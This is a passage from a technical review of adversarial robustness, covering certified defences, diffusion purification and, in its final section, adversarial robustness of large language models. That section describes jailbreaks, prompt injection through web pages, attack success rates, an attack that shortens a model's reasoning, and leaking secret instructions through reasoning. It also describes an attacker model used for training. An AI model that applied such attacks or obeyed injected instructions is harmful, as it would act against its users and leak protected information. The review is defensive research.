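The bound follows from a counting argument. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of bell-shaped distributions, among others. It means that in high dimensions, a smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. If the inputs have length about 1, the function typically differs from its average by only L/√d. Noisy labels vary much more than that, so the chance that a given smooth function fits one noisy label is about e^(−d/L²), and the chance that it fits n independent noisy labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of these is likely to fit all the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

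For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A ResNet18 has 11 million parameters and the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has about 366 million, so the bound on L is almost six times lower for the leading network. The absolute values mean little, because the formula leaves out constants and photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, far fewer parameters may be enough on other distributions, perhaps only about n. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any bounded data. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, compared with 1 for a single image, so the bound hardly depends on the amount of data.

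In Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, size is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. With nd parameters, the theorem no longer rules out a smooth fit, but training may not find one. The networks in Frei and colleagues' result, for example, end up fragile at any width. The theorem applies equally to ordinary and adversarial training, so it neither supports nor contradicts claims A, B and C. But it is one reason a small adversarially trained network may have trouble fitting its data robustly.

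### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a more general explanation: superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It can do this if most features are absent from any given input, because features that rarely occur together can share dimensions without much confusion. But their directions can't all be at right angles, so each feature slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small overlaps.

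For example, suppose 100 equally strong features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible. Two features then typically overlap by about 0.2. If an attacker changes only the target feature, a change of length 1 moves its stored value by 1. If the attacker spreads a change of the same length over all 100 features, in proportion to their overlap with the target, the stored value moves by √(100/20) ≈ 2.2.

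Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on 30 small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often the features occurred, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to l2 attacks as superposition increased, except for a dip in vulnerability where features were stored in opposite pairs.

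The reverse intervention was to train the same networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples. This reduced the number of features per dimension and roughly halved their average overlap. The resulting networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real network or change it at will. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's values from a few active features and should do worse when there is more superposition. They tested ResNet18s trained on ImageNet against l2 attacks of different strengths and found that reconstruction was better in more robust networks. They know of no explanation other than less superposition, but a layer whose values vary in fewer directions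 would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap less. There is also some doubt that the networks were ResNet18s, because the layer widths they list, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet50.

They also counted active features. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images attacked with PGD, as the account predicts. It rose only to 128 for images attacked with one-step methods. If the one-step attacks also fooled the network, as they usually do after ordinary training, they did so without activating many extra features.

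If this account is right, adversarial training makes a network robust by spreading its features further apart, which leaves room for fewer of them. That would help explain why it tends to lower clean accuracy and why larger networks benefit. It would also weaken the case for claims A and B, since any other method of reducing overlap should work too. But the evidence from real networks shows only that robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. Testing A or B would require reducing superposition without adversarial examples and then attacking the network.

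Superposition can't be the only cause of fragility. The clustered data has a separate dimension for every cluster, yet ReLU units learn averages. The network combines features even though it has room to keep them separate, and making it wider doesn't help.

### Data on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that, on the clustered data, the most accurate classifier is also nearly the most robust. Ordinary training can therefore produce a robust network if its implicit bias favors that classifier. On other data, accuracy and robustness conflict, and no choice of activation function can remove the conflict.

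*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes data with one robust feature and many weak ones. Suppose the robust feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each of 1,000 weak features is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by 0.1 toward the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but their average predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 moves each shift from 0.1 to −0.1, and the accuracy of the average falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the robust feature keeps 90% accuracy under the same attack.

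Ordinary training optimizes clean accuracy, so the better it works on this data, the more the network relies on the weak features. Adversarial training penalizes that reliance. Ordinary training on the original data therefore produces a fragile network for any architecture that can exploit all the features. This doesn't establish claim B, because someone who knew which features were weak could delete them before training, without generating any adversarial examples.

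Recent theorems are more about how adversarial training succeeds than about whether another method could. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify a new input from labelled examples supplied with it. The worst attack on these transformers has an exact formula, as it does for a linear classifier. Under the theorem's conditions, adversarial training of the last layer converges to the best possible robust classifier. Adversarial training is therefore sufficient in this setting, but the result doesn't show that it is necessary. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits two 2025 papers by Li and Li with explaining how networks learn robust features through adversarial training, and how memorising training examples makes a network less robust on new images.

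Photographs probably fall somewhere between the two kinds of data. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that fragile features help networks classify them. But with enough training data, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness may be small there. The smaller the conflict, the more likely it is that a suitable architecture or set of labels could make networks robust without adversarial training.

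## Certified defences and input purification

Min and Vidal's guarantee holds for idealised clusters of data, whereas a certified defence gives guarantees for individual photographs. It returns a label and a radius for each image, and no change to the image smaller than that radius can alter the label. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly with a radius at least that large.

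Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so gradient masking can't inflate it as it can accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. Several certified defences also use no adversarial examples in training, so they are a good test of claim B, that robustness requires fitting some part of the system to such examples.

### A limit on how fast the scores can change

The simplest certificate uses a network's Lipschitz constant L, defined here as the maximum l2 change in the vector of class scores per unit change in the image. Let M be the margin, the top score minus the second-highest, and let δ be an attacker's change to the image.

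1. The list of scores changes by some vector v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖.
2. To alter the answer, another class j has to catch up with the top class y, so vⱼ − v_y must be at least M.
3. A vector of a given length closes the gap fastest by lowering one score and raising the other equally, so vⱼ − v_y is at most √2 · ‖v‖.

Together these give M ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖, so no change shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

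can alter the answer.

For example, suppose a network with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 0.9 and "dog" a score of 0.6, a margin of 0.3. The smallest change to the scores that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 0.15 and raises "dog" by 0.15, with length √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21. Because L = 1, the image must change by at least as much as the scores do, so the certified radius is 0.21.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing this radius takes only one run of the network. But ordinary networks have a large L, which makes the radius small. They compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 removes it, so by the formula its L is at least 100. A network built to have L = 1 has a margin of only about 0.34, yet its certified radius is 0.24.

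### How orthogonal layers enforce the limit

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. Twenty layers that can each double the difference between two inputs could together multiply it by about a million. Designers therefore aim for a constant of 1 in every layer.

Dividing each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch any input would achieve this, but it also shrinks everything that the layer stretches less. If a useful signal shrinks by half in each of ten layers, only a thousandth of it remains, and the margin shrinks with it. An orthogonal matrix W avoids the problem because it satisfies WᵀW = I and so leaves every length unchanged:

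‖Wx − Wx′‖ = ‖x − x′‖

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build such a matrix from an unrestricted matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If V is a single column, W is a mirror reflection. With V = (1, 2), for example, W sends the vector (3, 4) to (−1.4, −4.8), and both have length 5. W stays orthogonal however training changes V.

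In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train W directly, multiplying it at each update by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the update in effect rotates W. To save time, they compute only the first few terms of the exponential. This introduces small errors, so they restore exact orthogonality after each pass through the data.

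The other parts of the network must satisfy the limit too. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of a quarter of its channels. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

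Limiting L doesn't by itself produce useful certificates, because the margins may be tiny. One orthogonal network in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) had 85% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy when its designers used training settings that favoured accuracy. Lipschitz networks therefore need a loss that rewards large margins. One version is

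max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

which reaches zero once the certified radius is ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the target margin is 0.71, so an image with a margin of 0.3 adds 0.41 to the loss.

This differs from adversarial training, although both aim at the worst case within ε, because it uses a formula instead of searching for a bad image and never generates an adversarial example. A Lipschitz network that is robust after such training therefore counts against both claim B and claim A (that robustness requires fitting the weights to adversarial examples).

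### The best Lipschitz certificates

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies reported for this kind of network. The table gives results for four versions. The second CIFAR-10 network was also trained on synthetic images, and the two ImageNet networks were trained for different radii.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 (0.14) | Certified, 72/255 (0.28) | Certified, 108/255 (0.42) | Certified, 1 |
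|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at radius 36/255, LipNeXt needed 23 times as many parameters to raise certified accuracy by 3.6 points, to 41.2% from the 37.6% of Lai and colleagues' 86-million-parameter network. That network reached 40.7% when it also trained on synthetic images, but LipNeXt used none on ImageNet, so 37.6% is the fairer comparison. At radius 1 the gain was larger, from an earlier network's 14.2% to 22.4%.

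These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

A common way of computing a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Underestimating the constant by 1% in each of 32 layers would inflate the radius by 38%. Orthogonal layers reduce this risk but don't remove it. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, and Brau and colleagues note that its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

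### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large its Lipschitz constant. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, train a base network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. To classify a new image, they make many noisy copies, run the base network on each and take the most common prediction.

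The noise training matters because ordinary training includes no images this noisy. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28, far larger than any radius the method certifies.

If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the certified l2 radius is

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In practice Cohen and colleagues assume the worst case for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

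The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. After a move of length 1, about 63% of the copies still get the original answer, so that answer wins the vote. The answer can change only when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the share falls to half.

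This argument is closely related to the one for Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base network. Averaging over noise therefore limits how fast the output can change, as orthogonal layers do.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1% per image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the bound on p_A is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit, but the added noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while σ = 1 gave 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.

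A single σ for all images is a compromise, because some images tolerate much more noise than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the method certifies it too and takes the smaller of the two radii. The paper reports relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier methods that vary σ: 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1 on CIFAR-10, and 8.6% and 17.1% at the same radii on ImageNet. Classifying an image takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

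### Smoothing with a ready-made denoiser

Training a classifier on heavy noise lowers its accuracy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoid this by removing the noise before an ordinary classifier sees the image. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to recover images from noisy versions. For each copy of the image, the procedure is as follows:

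1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. Find the noise level at which the diffusion model's training images were equally noisy. The model's training mixes √α of the image with √(1 − α) of noise, so the right level satisfies σ² = (1 − α)/α. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8.
3. Scale the image by √α and have the model estimate the clean image in a single step.
4. Classify the estimate.

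Carlini and colleagues then take a vote over the copies and compute the radius as before. The guarantee still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as one. A single denoising step gave higher accuracy than many steps, although generating an image from scratch works best with many. They suggest that repeated steps add new noise and destroy information about the original image.

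On ImageNet, this combination reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1, compared with 49% and 37% for Cohen and colleagues' method. Part of the improvement comes from a much stronger classifier and additional training data. The result at radius 1 is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%, although LipNeXt's guarantee requires no sampling and only one run of the network. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier process 825 images per second on one processor, so 100,000 noisy copies take about two minutes.

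### What an l2 radius covers on the usual benchmark

The usual CIFAR-10 benchmark uses an l∞ limit, whereas these certificates use an l2 limit. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of length

8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

An l2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the whole l∞ threat model. Conversely, an l2 radius of R covers every attack that changes each input value by at most R/√d, where d is the number of input values. The table converts several radii, using 224 × 224 pixels for ImageNet.

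| l2 radius | l∞ limit it covers, CIFAR-10 | l∞ limit it covers, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | 1.1/255 |
| 6.1 | 28/255 | 4/255 |

The 71.1% on ImageNet thus guarantees resistance to l∞ changes of up to about a third of one brightness step. The usual l∞ test allows four steps, so a small l2 certificate is little evidence of robustness on that test.

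Neither threat model is simply the stricter of the two, because an l2 attacker with a limit of 0.5 can also make changes that an l∞ limit of 8/255 forbids. For example, it can change a single pixel value by half the full range. To cover this change, an l∞ certificate would need a limit of 0.5 per value, about sixteen times the usual one.

A Lipschitz network can have an l∞ certificate if its designers bound its Lipschitz constant L in that norm. The certified radius is then M/(2L), where M is the classification margin. Orthogonal layers don't supply this bound because they preserve l2 length but can increase a vector's largest entry. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45° gives (√2, 0), whose largest entry is 41% bigger. In d dimensions, the largest entry can grow by a factor of up to √d.

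### Where adversarial training raises certified accuracy

Smoothing does not require adversarial examples, but it can benefit from them. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier during training and updates the base network on the resulting images. Another method, MACER, generates no adversarial examples and trains the network to increase the certified radius directly. Carlini and colleagues collected the certified accuracies of these and other methods on CIFAR-10:

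| Method | Adversarial examples in training | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, Cohen and colleagues | no | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| MACER | no | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| SmoothAdv | yes | 67.4% | 57.6% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| SmoothAdv, extra data | yes | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Ready-made denoiser and classifier | no | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
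| Same, with classifier fine-tuned | no | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raises certified accuracy over plain noise training by 14.6 points at radius 0.5 and 16.3 points at radius 1. But MACER achieves almost the same gains without adversarial examples, so most of the improvement seems to come from training for the certified radius, and adversarial examples are only one way to do that.

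Adversarial training has more of an advantage at larger radii. SmoothAdv with extra data leads the table at radii 0.75 and 1. On ImageNet at radius 3, SmoothAdv had 20% certified accuracy, MACER 14% and the ready-made denoiser 13.1%. The denoiser does best when there is little noise to remove, because heavy noise erases details that it can only estimate.

A recent method applies adversarial training to the denoiser's errors. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it trained on. Starting from random noise, they use gradient steps similar to PGD to find noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting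 images. They claim the highest certified accuracy yet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

This is adversarial training in the sense that the classifier learns from deliberately harmful inputs, though the search changes the smoothing noise rather than the image. If the claim holds up, the best certificates for smoothed networks now depend on a form of adversarial training.

### Purifying images with a diffusion model

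Purification also removes possible perturbations before classification, but it offers no certificate. In 2022, Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which adds enough random noise to an image to mask a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to recover a clean image over many denoising steps. An ordinary classifier then classifies the clean image, and neither network needs to be trained on adversarial examples.

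DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was first measured at 71.29%, more than five points above the 65.87% of a WideResNet-70-16 adversarially trained with additional data. Taken at face value, this result would have refuted claim C, that the highest measured robustness requires adversarial training.

Such a defence is hard to test because, like the oscillator networks, it is random and runs many steps before producing an output. A full white-box attack has to compute gradients through every denoising step and average them over many random draws. A common shortcut is to compute the gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged.

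*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows why the shortcut is weak against diffusion purifiers. The shortcut works reasonably well for blurring or JPEG compression, which leave most of an image unchanged. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the shortcut's gradients don't match what the purifier does. The study also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image. They mostly smooth a perturbation into a weaker or different one, which an attacker may still be able to exploit.

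Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim (2023) proposed a stronger evaluation that combines PGD with averaging over random draws (EoT). *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) treats this evaluation as the hard case, because earlier purifiers had seemed robust to AutoAttack and the shortcut. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later evaluations found the original tests had overestimated the benefit of diffusion models, and that one measured robust accuracy at 45.83%. That is 25 points below the first measurement and close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

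*Keep It Real* (2025) reports an even lower figure, an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, for a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The estimate comes from running 100 iterations of PGD with EoT on 64 images that were correctly classified before the attack, of which nine remained correct. With so few images, the true figure could easily be ten points higher. The purifier's randomness also causes some errors without any attack, and these lower the worst-case estimate. The experiment took two days on two large processors, so a full test on 10,000 images would take a great deal of computing time.

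Newer purifiers still face this problem. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's approach, averaging 20 draws per gradient, but tests only 512 images. At accuracies near 50%, the uncertainty is about four points either way, so small differences between purifiers mean little.

The 45.83% figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and better attacks have already lowered the original estimate substantially. If the true robust accuracy were 45.83%, it would still count against claim B, because adversarial training reaches accuracies in that range. Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser is better evidence, because it uses similar components and no future attack can lower its certified accuracy.

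### Claims A, B and C under l2 limits

Carlini and colleagues provide a clear counterexample to claims A and B by combining two ready-made models, a diffusion model trained to remove random noise and a classifier trained on ordinary labelled images. The combination has 63.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 0.5. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues had 70.90% accuracy under PGD at the same radius, so the certified figure is in the range that adversarial training reaches.

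Sampling error can't explain the result, because a 0.1% chance of error per image would produce about ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points. LipNeXt has no sampling error and certifies 55.8% of images at radius 0.42.

Defenders of claim B could instead make the weaker claim that robustness requires preparing the system for perturbations of some kind. The evidence is consistent with this. The diffusion model trained on noisy images, and LipNeXt's loss rewards large margins, while ordinary training without either usually gives almost no robustness. But random noise is drawn the same way for every network, without an attack or any knowledge of its weaknesses, so the weaker claim would no longer give adversarial examples a special role.

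These refutations hold only for the threat models that the certificates cover. To cover the usual l∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, and every method in the table above already has certified accuracy below 40% at radius 1. The leading adversarially trained network has 73.71% robust accuracy under that l∞ limit, so these certificates do not refute claim C for that threat model.

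Claim C is harder to judge under l2 limits, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' defence has 65.5% certified accuracy and 91.2% clean accuracy, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between them. It would refute claim C at that radius if its certified accuracy were higher than every adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, but 65.5% is below even the 70.90% of Ilyas and colleagues' ResNet-50, which used no extra data.

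## Evidence from large language models

Many large language models now browse the web, read email and act on a user's behalf. An attacker can jailbreak a model by wording a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model do something the user didn't ask for.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write adversarial training in a form that also fits text:

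min over θ of E [ max over t in T of L(θ, t(x), y) ]

Here T is the set of changes that leave the correct answer y the same. For images, T is usually every change within ε, and PGD can search it. Text has no such limit, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole page may leave its meaning the same. Developers can judge individual altered texts, but they can't search all of T in advance. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes them harder to list.

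### Why the scores are not comparable with robust accuracy

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is measured with a fixed ε and a known label for every image. For a language model, evaluators have to decide which behaviour counts as a failure. This is easy if the attacker wants the model to output a particular word, but people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

Most studies report the attack success rate, the share of attacks or test cases in which the attacker gets the unwanted behaviour. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker has. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would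 succeed 99% of the time, so some test cases must be much harder to attack than others.

### Model size and adversarial training

The best evidence on what adversarial training adds comes from smaller models, because researchers can train the same model with and without it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers for up to six tasks, including detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and checking whether two passwords match. The attacker could add a short string to the text. The attack success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a low rate doesn't imply high accuracy.

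Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, a gradient-based white-box attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The effect of size was similarly inconsistent among the Qwen2.5 classifiers.

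Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests, and found that the larger models were always more robust. But those models had already been through safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Each round of adversarial training began with an attack on the current model that produced 200 new examples. These were added to a pool, and the model was trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. After five rounds, which produced only 1,000 attacked examples in total, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought attack success below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training of image classifiers tends to lower it. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level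 of robustness.

The protection did not extend to every change in the attack. The models had trained on strings added at the end of the text. When the string was placed nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it was placed at the beginning, no model reliably stayed robust. Image networks trained against l∞ attacks are similarly vulnerable to artificial fog.

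The attacker also gained more from extra computation than the defender did. At each model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defence could eventually win if this trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

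*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three models, which had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, had been adversarially trained. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted a sentence succeeded more often as model size increased.

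Scaling up ordinary training was therefore not a reliable substitute for adversarial training in these experiments. But Howe and colleagues didn't compare adversarial training with other defences, such as filters or paraphrasing the input, so they showed that it works but didn't establish that it is necessary.

### More computation at answer time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can let it write more of them. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra computation makes two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks in the study or tell them anything about the attacks.

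The clearest results come from tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In arithmetic problems, the attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore, and used it to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate, but for any fixed effort the rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On a web-browsing task with injected instructions, enough reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

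OpenAI also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much computation the model was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of computation, then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Computation level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
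| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level is clearly the weakest. With 80 trials per level, the differences between the top three in the middle column could easily be due to chance.

Extra reasoning did not help everywhere:

- When an automated attacker could freely reword harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of computation. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a reworded request may no longer violate OpenAI's rules even though the grader counts the answer as harmful. Against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, more reasoning did help.
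- On some tasks, attack success first rose with computation and fell only later. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.
- An attacker can try to make the model reason less. One such attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor can flag unusually short reasoning, which makes this attack easier to notice.
- In a white-box test, the attacker directly changed the numbers that represent text inside the model. More reasoning helped on nearly all tasks, but an attacker with enough unrestricted changes succeeded almost every time.

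The study also tested images perturbed by up to 16/255 per pixel value. A version of o1 with image input classified more of them correctly as it reasoned for longer. But the images were made to fool Google's Bard, so this was a transfer attack and gives little evidence of how o1 would do against a white-box attack.

These results don't refute claim B, that some part of the system must be fitted to adversarial examples. The models had gone through safety training, which may have included adversarial prompts of other kinds. The study also didn't compare the models with adversarially trained versions, so it can't show whether extra reasoning could replace adversarial training.

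### Later tests of extra reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. As its reasoning lengthened, one model, QwQ-32B, went from correctly ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%, and from keeping a secret in its instructions about 60% of the time to about 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed in any of the models, which agrees with OpenAI's result on ambiguous tasks.

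The prompts included an explicit rule to ignore other instructions, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helps a model notice and follow such a rule. If so, a model without a clear rule would benefit less from longer reasoning.

The effect reversed when they examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained nothing the attacker wanted fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that L tokens reveal it is at least

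1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues note that the practical danger depends on the attacker's aim. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but an injected instruction may do no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it.

Two other studies suggest that extra reasoning supplements adversarial training more than it replaces it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation consistently helped more when the model was already robust, for example through adversarial training, and that model size did not explain the difference. *SecInfer* (2025) reports that existing ways of spending more computation on an answer give only limited protection against prompt injection. Many of these methods were designed to improve general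 ability, but an injection pushes the model's errors in one direction, so the errors don't cancel out.

In 2026, reasoning showed no sign of protecting a deployed model from attacks. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running as a browser agent with its safeguards on, succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and never without it. The difference is too small to show that reasoning does harm.

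### What developers report doing

OpenAI and Google say they adversarially train deployed models against prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the most elaborate method. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. It had used earlier attacking models to train each production model since GPT-5.3. This method is close to the min-max problem, but uses a language model instead of PGD to search for attacks.

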